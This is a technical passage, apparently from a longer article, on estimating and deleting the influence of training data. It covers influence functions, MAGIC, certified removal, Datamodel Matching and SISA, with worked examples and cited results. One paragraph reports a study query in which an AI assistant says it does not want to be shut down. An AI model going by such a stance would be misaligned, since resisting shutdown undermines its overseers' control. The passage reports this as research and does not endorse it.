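where *H<sub>R</sub>* is the Hessian on the retain set and *L<sub>F</sub>* is the average loss on the forget set. For the number 10, ρ is a quarter, so the multiplier is a third. A third of −6 is −2, as required. The influence function used a quarter because it ignored the fact that each remaining number counts for more once the 10 has gone. With a million examples and one deletion, the difference between the two multipliers would hardly matter.

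Estimating the effect on a prediction adds another error. Suppose the test number is 5. The loss on it is 0.5 when θ is 4 and 4.5 when θ is 2, so deleting the 10 raises the loss by 4. The influence formula predicts a rise of only 1.5 because it uses linear approximations for both the change in the parameter and the effect of that change on the loss.

### Where the assumptions fail

The Hessian has a row and a column for each parameter, so its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang estimate that building and inverting it takes on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations for a model with *p* parameters and *n* training examples. One of their test models had 2,616 parameters, so its Hessian had about 6.8 million entries, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. A language model with 8 billion parameters would have a Hessian with 6.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries,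 which would fill 128 million terabytes at two bytes each. The *p*³ operations alone would take about 16 million years on a chip that performed 10<sup>15</sup> of them a second. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation* that the computation required makes deletion algorithms based on the standard formula impractical for large models.

The derivation would not hold for neural networks even with unlimited computing power, because it assumes that the loss has one lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, connected by long, nearly flat valleys, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches one. The derivation requires the gradient of the average loss to be zero, which it is not when training stops early. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the Hessian has no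 inverse, and if the loss curves downwards in some direction, the model is not at a minimum.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a positive number λ to each diagonal entry of the Hessian so that an inverse exists. Damping also changes the estimate. In the mean example, setting λ to 1 raises the Hessian from 1 to 2 and halves the estimated shift, so the estimate becomes 3.25 instead of 2.5, further from the 2 that retraining gives. The mathematics of deletion does not determine λ, so somebody has to choose it.

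Because training is partly random, retraining also has no single result, and the standard formula takes no account of the starting parameters or the order of the data. If two identical models saw the same page at different points in training, the formula would look only at their final parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the expected squared error of any estimate into two parts:

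$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f - \mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

Here *f* is the output of a model retrained on the changed data, and *f̂* is its predicted value. A better method can reduce the first term, the distance between the prediction and the average output of retrained models. The second term is the variation between training runs, which no method that uses only the choice of data can reduce.

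A forget set often contains many examples, and the effect of deleting them together may differ from the sum of their individual effects. Suppose the developer deletes both 3 and 10 from the four numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, whose mean is 4. Deleting only the 3 raises the mean by 0.33, and deleting only the 10 lowers it by 2. Adding these actual changes to the original mean gives 2.33, but the mean of the remaining numbers is 1.5. Adding the two influence estimates instead gives 2.75, which is even less accurate. A single Newton step on the remaining pair gives the correct mean of 1.5.

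Redundant examples, such as the 1,000 pages about the bridge, can cause much larger errors. The first-order estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. If each page's score is close to zero because the other 999 would make up for its absence, the sum can't predict the effect of removing all 1,000.

### Approximations and what they give up

The formula never needs the inverse Hessian on its own, only its product with a gradient. Koh and Liang exploit this by using methods that approach the product step by step. One of them, called LiSSA, starts with a gradient *v* and repeatedly applies the rule

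$$v_{j} = v + (I - H)\,v_{j-1}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix, the equivalent of the number 1. If *H* were the single number 0.5 and *v* were 1, the sequence would run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1 divided by 0.5. At each step the method uses the Hessian for one randomly chosen example, and computing that Hessian's product with a vector takes about as long as computing a gradient. In one of Koh and Liang's tests, 50,000 such steps were enough for an accurate estimate, fewer than the 55,000 images in the training set.

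This saves memory but still takes a lot of computation. For a large network, each new query may require thousands of steps. The steps also introduce random error, and the sequence can fail to converge if the user scales the loss badly.

Kronecker-factored approximations avoid the repetition by simplifying the Hessian. They ignore the entries that link different layers of the network and replace each layer's block with a combination of two much smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full block has 2.56 × 10<sup>14</sup> entries. The two small matrices have 32 million entries in total, and inverting them is enough to invert the approximate block. The approximation assumes that the inputs and the gradients are unrelated, and that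 a change in one layer doesn't affect the curvature in another. The most common version, EK-FAC, corrects the amount of curvature in each direction.

Gradient tracing leaves the Hessian out altogether. The developer saves copies of the model during training and compares the gradients of the two examples at each one:

$$\sum_{t}\eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_t)$$

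Here θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the model at checkpoint *t* and η<sub>*t*</sub> is the size of the training step. When the gradients point in similar directions, a training step on *z* also reduces the loss on the test example. The score therefore measures how much an example helped during training. It doesn't account for what the model would have learned from other examples if that one had been missing. In the bridge example, each of the 1,000 pages could be credited with teaching the model the year, even though the model would have learned it without any one of them. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, accept that tracing works well for interpreting predictions, but note that it can't substitute for leaving an example out.

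Linear datamodels, which Ilyas and other researchers introduced in 2022, take the opposite approach and learn the effect of the data from actual retraining. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on one query, and fits an equation of the form

$$\hat f(\text{subset}) = b + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{subset}} w_i$$

The weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is the average effect of including example *i*. The method doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, and averaging over many runs reduces the effect of random seeds. But the developer has to retrain the model many times to fit an equation meant to avoid retraining. The weights also depend on the size of the subsets. For example, among the six possible pairs from 1, 2, 3 and 10, those with the 10 have an average mean of 6 and those without it have an average mean of 2. A datamodel fitted to pairs would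 therefore estimate the effect of the 10 as 4, twice the effect of deleting it from the full set.

TRAK, from 2023, is designed to make similar predictions with far fewer trained models. It treats the finished network as a linear model and uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, so the matrix it has to invert is small. It repeats the calculation on several models or checkpoints and averages the results. According to Ilyas and Engstrom, most of the computation goes into calculating one gradient for each training example and each query, repeated for every model. TRAK misses the detail that the projection discards and any effect that a linear model can't represent.

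### How closely the estimates match retraining

The direct way to test an estimate is to delete some examples, train again and compare the predicted changes with the real ones. Researchers usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real changes and about 0 when they are unrelated. Many use Spearman correlation, which measures only how well the predictions match the order of the real changes, so a method can score 1 even if every change it predicts is ten times too large.

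Koh and Liang found a close match for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single lowest point. They also tried a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits, with 2,616 parameters. It had not finished converging after 500,000 training steps, and they had to add damping. For the 100 training images with the highest estimated influence on one test image, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. (This was Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line.)

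Basu and colleagues then tested how far this success extended, starting with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough for them to calculate the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a common training penalty that discourages large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it. Because the calculation used the exact Hessian, these failures were not caused by errors in approximating it.

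They then tested larger networks on two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each network they chose two test images, one with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They compared estimated and actual influence for the 40 training images that seemed to matter most. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay.

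| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The estimates generally became less accurate as the networks became deeper, though not consistently. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-18 did better without weight decay, with a correlation of 0.69 for the highest-loss image. Accuracy also depended on the test image. In a separate test of the smallest network, correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.92.

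Basu and colleagues also tested influence functions on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, using a ResNet-50 with 25.5 million parameters. The correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining was unreliable at this scale. When they continued training the original model on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68. A change that large could easily hide the effect of deleting one photograph. The low correlations therefore don't show how much of the error came from the influence function, and Basu and colleagues suggest testing groups of examples instead. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the earlier experiments because the cause of the fragility was still unclear.

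Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, offer an explanation. They divide the difference between an influence estimate and true retraining into five parts:

- Influence functions describe a minimum near the current parameters, while retraining from a random start may lead to a different minimum.
- Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.
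- If the original training stopped early, the retrained model may differ because it trained for longer, not because of the deletion.
- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- Approximate methods don't compute the inverse Hessian exactly.

Bae and colleagues measured these sources of error on tasks that included image classification and language modelling. The choice of minimum, the damping and the early stopping accounted for most of the difference in every task. For most networks, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse contributed no more than a tenth as much. The example of the mean, where the straight-line approximation caused all of the error, is therefore a poor guide to the errors that arise when someone deletes one example from a large dataset.

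Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good estimates of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It measures how the model would change if one raised its loss on the deleted example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. The estimates matched this quantity well even where they failed to match retraining. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from the old parameters and retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, but Bae and colleagues count the difference between the two as one of the main sources of error.

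Answering the substitute question is enough for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled photographs, where a developer needs a list to inspect. Bae and colleagues argue that the response function can provide one. Koh and Liang had earlier used their original method in a similar way on hospital records. They arranged the training data so that only four children remained, three of whom had returned to hospital, and the model made many mistakes about other children. According to the influence scores, those four were 30 to 40 times more influential than any other patient. Influence removal is more demanding, because a calculation designed to keep the model close to its current state can leave behind changes that retraining would have undone.

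### Language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the formula to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network previously studied this way had 300 million. They used EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian and reused each training gradient for dozens of queries. They also restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers and searched only a fraction of the training text.

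One query was a conversation in which an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty most influential passages mostly shared short strings of words with the conversation, such as "continue existing", and had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a science-fiction story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that the models' typical answers don't come from memorising a handful of texts.

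These results are plausible, but Grosse and colleagues did not check them by retraining. They compared their estimates with the proximal Bregman response and found that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. They say it is an open question how well that response describes what happens in training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations inside a model. The experiment supports the approximation of the Hessian at this scale, but it doesn't show that deleting the science-fiction passage would make the model more willing to be shut down.

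Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a mostly negative answer. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters each, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful examples into harmless fine-tuning data, asked the resulting model for something harmful, and checked whether three influence methods ranked the harmful examples as most influential.

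When half the data were harmful, the three methods correctly identified the most influential example between 92.5% and 95% of the time on Llama 2. When harmful examples made up only 8% of the data, their accuracy was 0.1%, 0.3% and 7.3%. A much simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, scored 97.7%. On a set of arithmetic problems, the influence methods scored 98% or 99% with Llama 2, but the simpler method scored 100%.

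Li and colleagues assumed that the most influential examples must belong to the same category as the query, and did not test this by leaving individual examples out. The assumption is questionable. For a model's numbered instructions on insider trading, one influence method picked out a harmless answer about recycling paper, which was also a numbered list and could have taught the model something about the format. But harmful examples clearly mattered as a group. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. A method that can't find the harmful examples is of little use to someone trying to remove them.

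Li and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. With LoRA, damping can dominate the Hessian so much that its inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the method then does little more than compare gradients. Accuracy was also unstable during fine-tuning. Finally, they argue that a change in parameters is a poor measure of a change in behaviour. Harmful and harmless fine-tuning both moved Llama 2's parameters by a distance of about 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. This argument is weaker than the others because the formula for a test example depends on the direction of the parameter change as well as its size. Two changes of equal size can therefore have very different predicted effects.

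Researchers still use these estimates. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) uses EK-FAC to study how language models learn grammar, and adjusts the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients don't dominate. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example can score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the query. In the bridge example, a page about a different bridge might score highly for a question about the opening year because it uses the same sentence structure. A developer who wanted to know where the model learned the year would have to rule that out.

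### Differentiating through the whole of training

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the inverse Hessian by following the actual training run. It calculates a metagradient, the rate at which the finished model's output would change if an example had carried slightly more weight throughout training. Working backwards from the finished model, it calculates how a change in the parameters at each training step would have affected the final output, and how much each example in that step's batch contributed. Adding up these contributions across steps gives the influence of every training example on one prediction.

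MAGIC accounts for the order of the data, early stopping and how each step affects later ones. Saving the model after every step would require far too much storage, so MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few intermediate models and recomputes the others as needed. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters. *GUILD* (2026) uses MAGIC to work out which demonstrations help in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from recorded demonstrations.

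MAGIC also has a narrower target. Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and the data order, so that retraining on a given dataset always produces the same model. This removes the variation between runs that no method could predict. They then delete random portions of the data, retrain, and compare the retrained models' losses with the predicted ones.

MAGIC predicted how deleting a random 1% of the training data would change ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Its predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with the actual changes, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC's correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes almost exactly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC got even the order of magnitude wrong.

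The accuracy fell as the deleted share rose from 1% to 20%. MAGIC's result, which Ilyas and Engstrom call the exact influence function, is exact only for the rate of change at the starting point. If training had reached the mean, MAGIC would still predict 2.5 rather than 2 for the four numbers. The effects of random deletions are also relatively easy to predict. A random 1% of the bridge model's training data would contain about 10 of the 1,000 pages that give the opening year, so about 990 would remain. A forget set containing all 1,000 would be a much harder test.

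The original training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight causes only a small change in the metagradient. Ordinary training often isn't, so the developer may need to alter it beforehand. One workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into training, but this leaves out the influence of everything the model saw earlier. The Gemma experiment likewise covered only the fine-tuning data. It did not measure the influence of pretraining text, which most requests to remove data from a language model would concern.

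In practice, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model for each prediction it explains. One CIFAR-10 image takes about 15 minutes on a single A100 chip, which is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC for a single prediction. But MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of predictions, while that of the other two methods stays roughly constant. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training cost, explaining one of that model's predictions would cost between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. Retraining once without the forget set would be cheaper, and the developer could then test any number of predictions on the retrained model. MAGIC makes more sense when there are many possible forget sets and few predictions to check, because one calculation per prediction covers every possible deletion.

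*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that reduce the computation needed to study many predictions. MAGIC would need 1,000 backward passes through training to analyse 1,000 predictions. Chen and colleagues observe that a single pass can measure any weighted combination of predictions. Since many predictions depend on the training data in similar ways, a smaller number of well-chosen combinations can be enough to approximate the rest. The first algorithm, MAGE, is designed to recover the influence scores as closely as possible, and the second, SPELL, to rank the effects of different deletions correctly.

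Both did better than the alternatives in tests on ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. Each measurement still involves a pass back through the entire training run, so for a model the size of Grok 4, even one would probably take more compute than retraining.

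## Using influence estimates to delete data

An influence estimate predicts how retraining would change a model, but the developer still has to make the change. For simple models, the developer can apply the predicted change directly to the parameters and add random noise to hide the remaining error. The result is provably nearly indistinguishable from a retrained model, but the proof does not extend to ordinary neural networks. Datamodel Matching, a method from 2024, predicts what a retrained network would output and fine-tunes the existing network towards those predictions. It came close to retraining in tests on small image classifiers, but preparing the predictions for the main tests took about 10,000 times as much computing as retraining once. Developers can avoid estimation if they plan for deletion before training starts and keep the right records.

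### Certified removal

Guo and colleagues designed a procedure, called certified removal, that meets the (ε, δ) standard of closeness to retraining. It applies to linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. The training loss must include a penalty on large weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. To remove an example, the developer takes a Newton step from the trained weights *w*\*:

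$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

Here Δ is the gradient of the removed example's share of the loss, and *H* is the Hessian of the loss summed, rather than averaged, over the remaining examples. With a squared-error loss, as in the mean of four numbers, the step is exact, so no noise is needed.

With other losses, such as logistic loss, a small error remains. Guo and colleagues measure it by the gradient residual, the slope of the remaining data's loss at the new weights. Perfect retraining would bring this slope to zero. For logistic regression on *n* examples, with inputs scaled to a length of at most 1, they prove that the residual after one removal is at most 1/(λ²(*n* − 1)). Doubling the data roughly halves this limit, and doubling λ divides it by four.

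Even a tiny residual can reveal the removed example, because its direction depends on that example. To hide the direction, the developer draws a random vector *b* before training and adds *b*·*w* to the loss. If a later removal leaves a residual *u*, retraining with *b* − *u* instead of *b* would have produced exactly the same weights. When *u* is much smaller than *b* usually is, the two draws are almost equally likely, so someone who sees the weights but not *b* can hardly tell an approximate removal from a true retraining.

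Residuals add up over successive removals, so the noise provides a limited budget. If each entry of *b* has a standard deviation of σ, the total may reach

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2\ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

With ε at 1 and δ at 0.0001, the budget is about 0.23σ. After each removal, the developer calculates an upper bound on the new residual and adds it to the running total. Once the total exceeds the budget, the developer has to retrain from scratch with fresh noise. Guo and colleagues found that their best bounds were far above the true residuals, so developers following the procedure will retrain earlier than necessary.

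Certified removal was timed on four tasks. In three of them, a neural network first converted the inputs into features, and removal was applied only to the linear classifier that used those features.

| Task | Source of the features | Time to remove | Time to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling handwritten 3s from 8s | Raw images | 0.04 seconds | 15.6 seconds |
| Classifying scenes in a million photographs | Network trained on public data | 0.48 seconds | 124 seconds |
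| Judging whether film reviews are positive | Network trained on public data | 0.07 seconds | 61.5 seconds |
| Reading house numbers | Network trained with differential privacy | 0.27 seconds | 1.5 hours |

The noise and the stronger penalty reduce accuracy. Supporting more than 10,000 removals lowered the scene classifier's accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Some examples use up the budget faster than others. Removing oddly shaped handwritten digits required the largest updates, while removing typical 3s and 8s required very small ones.

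The proof needs a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl. The penalty on large weights ensures that the bowl has exactly one lowest point. Retraining must end there, so a small residual guarantees that the updated weights are close to the retrained ones. A neural network's loss can have many valleys, with zero slope at the bottom of each. The removed example may be the reason training ended in one valley rather than another, in which case a Newton step would move the model closer to the bottom of that valley, not the one retraining would reach. Guo and colleagues therefore list non-convex losses as unsupported.

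Their experiments with neural networks avoid this difficulty by leaving the network unchanged. If the network learned only from public data that nobody wants removed, the guarantee for the linear classifier is enough. If it learned from private data, the developer has to train it with differential privacy and add its ε and δ to those of the classifier. On the house numbers, with a total ε of about 0.1, this combination reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy. Neither arrangement protects a person whose article is in a language model's pretraining data unless the developer trained the whole model with differential privacy.

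Even for convex models, one Newton step may not be enough. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that when the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, removing a single example takes at least two Newton steps if the model is to stay accurate.

### The missing targets problem

Without a proof for neural networks, developers mostly fine-tune them. Training further on the retain set alone changes little, because the model already fits the forget set and nothing in this training raises the loss on it. Many methods therefore add gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set preserves performance elsewhere. The loss on a forget example should rise only to the level it would have in a retrained model, but the developer doesn't know that level. Georgiev, Rinberg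 and colleagues (2024) call this the missing targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*.

Gradient ascent can overshoot the retrained model, as the mean of four numbers shows. At θ = 4, the loss on the number 10 is 18. Retraining without the 10 would give θ = 2 and raise that loss to 32. Gradient ascent on the 10 with a step size of 0.1 moves θ from 4 to 3.40, then 2.74, then 2.01, which is almost exactly the retrained value. Nothing in the calculation identifies the third step as the place to stop. The next step takes θ to 1.22, and it keeps falling from there because the loss on the 10 can grow without limit.

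A real forget set makes this harder because each example has its own target. In the bridge example, retraining without page 417 removes the watchman's name but not the opening year, while gradient ascent on the page makes both less probable. Retraining can also raise the loss on retained examples that resemble the deleted ones, so it isn't always right to keep the loss on the retain set unchanged.

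Georgiev and colleagues observed the problem in SCRUB, a popular method that pushes a model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions the same. They tracked individual CIFAR-10 images as SCRUB ran. Different images reached their targets at different times, and many then went past them, so no single stopping time would have been right for all of them.

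Gradient ascent can overshoot so far that it destroys the model. Wu and colleagues tried to remove the influence of 5,000 randomly chosen training images from a CIFAR-10 classifier. Models retrained without those images still classified 94.75% of them correctly, because the images were no different from new test images to those models. After gradient ascent, the classifier got only 20.02% of them right, and its accuracy on the retained images and the test images also fell to about 20%. Judging the method only by low accuracy on the removed images would therefore have made it look successful.

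### Predicting the targets

Georgiev and colleagues first tested what a developer could do if the missing outputs of a retrained model were available. They retrained models without the forget set, recorded their outputs, and fine-tuned the original model to reproduce them, a method they call oracle matching. The fine-tuning reduced the squared difference between the two models' outputs on the whole forget set and a sample of the retain set. A sample of about 4% of the training data was enough to represent the retained images. Oracle matching closely reproduced the retrained models' behaviour, even on images outside the fine-tuning sample, and used less than 5% of the computing that full retraining takes. Retraining from scratch took more than 60% of a full run to perform as well on the forget set.

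Oracle matching isn't a usable deletion method, since it needs the retrained model it is supposed to replace. But it needs only that model's outputs on a limited number of images, and data attribution can predict those. Datamodel Matching puts the two together:

1. Before any deletion request, the developer fits a linear datamodel for each image, using many models trained on random halves of the data. The weight β<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) estimates how much training example *i* contributes to the output on image *x*.
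2. When a request arrives, the developer takes the current model's output on each image in the fine-tuning sample and subtracts the contributions of the forget set *S*:

$$h(x) = f(x,\theta) - \sum_{i \in S}\beta_i(x)$$

3. The developer fine-tunes the model until its output on each of these images is close to *h*(*x*).

Suppose a model gives a photograph of a dog a score of 6.0 for the label "dog". The forget set contains that photograph, with a weight of 1.5, and two similar ones, with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. Subtracting these weights from the score gives a target of 3.8. Once the score reaches 3.8, the squared difference is zero and fine-tuning stops changing it, whereas gradient ascent would keep changing the model. For an image unrelated to the forget set, the weights are close to zero, so the target is roughly the current score.

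A developer could stop after the subtraction and correct the model's outputs whenever somebody uses it. Georgiev and colleagues found that these corrected outputs were close to those of retrained models. But the developer would have to keep the original parameters, which still depend on the deleted data, and estimate a separate datamodel for every new input.

Georgiev and colleagues tested the full method, Datamodel Matching, on ResNet-9 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 networks trained on Living-17, a subset of ImageNet. Some forget sets were random, but most were harder to remove because they contained related images, such as dogs facing the same way. For each method, they compared the outputs of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, using a score that is zero when the two distributions are identical. Datamodel Matching came close to full retraining and outperformed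 every earlier method they tried, several of which often scored worse than leaving the model alone. It was least accurate on some of the retained images. Georgiev and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning partly undid the original model's overfitting to those images.

When Georgiev and colleagues left out cross-influence and kept only each image's effect on itself, the predicted outputs were just as good for random forget sets but worse for the related images. In the dog example, counting only self-influence would give a target of 4.5 instead of 3.8. People who ask for deletion usually want related items removed, such as all the photographs from one account, so a practical method probably can't ignore cross-influence.

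An experiment with a linear model gives another reason why the targets help. Georgiev and colleagues trained the model, which had 400 parameters, on 100 examples and then removed five. Less than 0.01% of the change required by retraining lay in directions that could be found from the retained examples. Matching the retrained model's outputs on those examples alone therefore made almost no progress, while matching them on all 100 worked quickly. Combining ordinary training with gradient ascent also made fast progress at first, since it used the forget set, but then overshot. With a very strong penalty on large weights and no random sampling of examples, however, ordinary training on the retain set was slightly faster than oracle matching.

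### The cost of the predictions

The figure of less than 5% excludes the computing needed to build the datamodels. For their main results, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of the data, though they found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. If computing grows in proportion to the amount of data, training 20,000 models takes as much computing as 10,000 full retrainings, and training 1,000 takes as much as 500. Each deletion then saves about 95% of one retraining, so even with 1,000 models the developer would have to handle more than 500 separate requests before the method saved any computing overall.

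Georgiev and colleagues do not count the computation needed to estimate the datamodels, as is common in unlearning research, because the same datamodels can serve many deletion requests. This is reasonable for a small classifier that receives a steady stream of requests, but less convincing for a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train and that its developer may replace within a year. They tested only single requests and warn that, after many updates, the model may change so much that the datamodels need recalibrating.

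Georgiev and colleagues also tried replacing the regression with TRAK, which took about a thousandth as much computing. The results were worse than with the full datamodels but much better than with earlier methods. Any improvement in data attribution should therefore improve deletion too. They report that even the attribution methods that need the least computing take about as much as training the original model.

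### Two less direct uses

Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Deep Perturbation Learning, which uses influence estimates to change the training images rather than the parameters. The technique, introduced in 2023 to improve ordinary training, makes small changes to pixels and labels so that a training step on the changed data moves the model in a desired direction. In principle, this could be the direction in which retraining would move it. Wu and colleagues asked whether these changes could delete data on their own, preserve a model's accuracy while another method deleted the data, or give another deletion method a faster start. They set pass criteria for each use in advance and compared the results with models retrained from the same random seeds.

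The public code calculated the pixel changes on images that it had randomly cropped, flipped and rescaled, then applied them to the original images, where the same pixel could show a different part of the picture. The label changes were so small that rounding removed them. Wu and colleagues corrected the image changes and stopped using the label changes in their later tests. They then removed 5,000 random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives results for one seed, and its last column is the average difference from the retrained model across several measures of accuracy and privacy.

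| Model | Accuracy on forget set | Test accuracy | Difference from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.58% | 94.39% | 0 |
| Saliency Unlearning | 99.04% | 94.27% | 1.75 |
| Adversarial Machine Unlearning | 99.72% | 93.47% | 3.94 |
| Best result with influence-derived changes | 100.00% | 94.53% | 4.37 |

The influence-derived changes left the model still fitting every deleted image. Stronger changes raised the loss on the forget set but also lowered test accuracy. The technique failed as a deletion method with all three seeds, and it passed as a way of preserving accuracy with one of the three. It never passed as a head start, partly because calculating the changes added 47 to 63 seconds to each run.

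These experiments are a fair test of one technique, but they don't refute influence estimates in general. Even if the formula is good, changing pixels may be unable to produce the parameter change it calls for. Wu and colleagues removed only random images and limit their conclusion accordingly. Their check on another dataset, Tiny ImageNet, was inconclusive for direct deletion because the released code prepared images differently for training and evaluation. That mismatch alone reduced one model's measured accuracy from 57.59% to 12.28%, far more than any difference between the methods.

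Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *When unlearning is free*, used influence estimates to decide which examples a developer can skip when unlearning, since an example with almost no influence should need almost no unlearning. They ranked all the training examples by estimated influence, removed the lowest-ranked from both the forget set and the retain set, and ran an existing unlearning method on the rest. To check the ranking, they retrained models without the lowest-ranked examples. With the best estimates, they could leave out about 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the retrained model still classified the omitted images about as well as before.

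They then applied the idea to the three highest-ranked methods from a 2023 unlearning competition. Removing low-influence examples from both sets cut the running time by up to about half with little change in accuracy. When they deleted entire classes from CIFAR-10 and shortened only the forget set, the average time fell by 14%, from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds. Membership inference was no more accurate when the methods skipped low-influence examples. In one test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 50.9% of the time after the method processed the full forget set and 50.7% after the method skipped the lowest-ranked 60% of examples.

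The time saved depends on whether one counts the time spent calculating influence scores. For CIFAR-10, the slowest estimate took 25,537 seconds, or about seven hours. At 20 seconds saved per deleted class, a developer would need about 1,260 deletions to recover that time. A simpler ranking uses gradients recorded during the original training and takes almost no extra computation, but a developer who didn't record them can't use it.

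Skipping examples one by one also risks ignoring their combined effect, as with the 1,000 pages about the bridge. Kleiman and colleagues prove that the error from adding up individual estimates is small when the forget set is a small share of the training data. But their proof assumes a convex loss and bounds the average change in test loss, which could be small even if the loss changes a lot on the few questions about the bridge.

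### Language models

None of these results shows that influence estimates can delete text from a large language model. Datamodel Matching would need to predict how all of the model's outputs change. A CIFAR-10 image classifier has ten possible outputs for each image, while a language model scores many thousands of possible next words or word fragments at every position in a text. Georgiev and colleagues say that extending their method directly would be computationally heavy and that language modelling will need additional techniques.

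Researchers have proposed methods that need less computation. *RapidUn* (2025) uses influence to reweight parameters. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes approximations that remove part of an example's influence without full retraining. It reports that targeted prompts can still extract memorised information after influence-based updates. This is strong evidence that unlearning failed if the extracted text appeared only in the forget set. If copies remain elsewhere in the training data, a model retrained without the forget set might also reproduce the text.

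### Retraining only the affected part

A developer who prepares before training can avoid estimating influence. In SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a scheme by Bourtoule and colleagues, the developer trains separate models on separate portions of the data, called shards. The developer divides each shard into slices and adds them to the training one at a time, saving the model before each addition. Retraining can then restart from the last version saved before the deleted data was added.

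The developer must keep all these copies, the training data, and a record of where each example went. With 20 shards of ten slices each, that could mean 200 saved models. In return, the result is exact even for neural networks, because no remaining model has trained on the deleted example. However, the guarantee is only that the result is equivalent to retraining the same collection of small models. A single model trained on all the data might behave differently, and the developer might have preferred it for its accuracy.

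Scattered requests reduce the savings quickly. If 20 requests fall at random across 20 equal shards, they affect about 13 of them on average. After 100 requests, almost every shard needs at least some retraining.

Newer systems apply the same principle to the parts that developers add to a finished language model. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes one system that confines different data to different small sets of added parameters and another that divides private data among separately trained prompts. Deleting an example then means changing one small component. The guarantee covers only the data used to train those components, and anything the underlying model learned in pretraining remains.

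### Replaying a recorded training run

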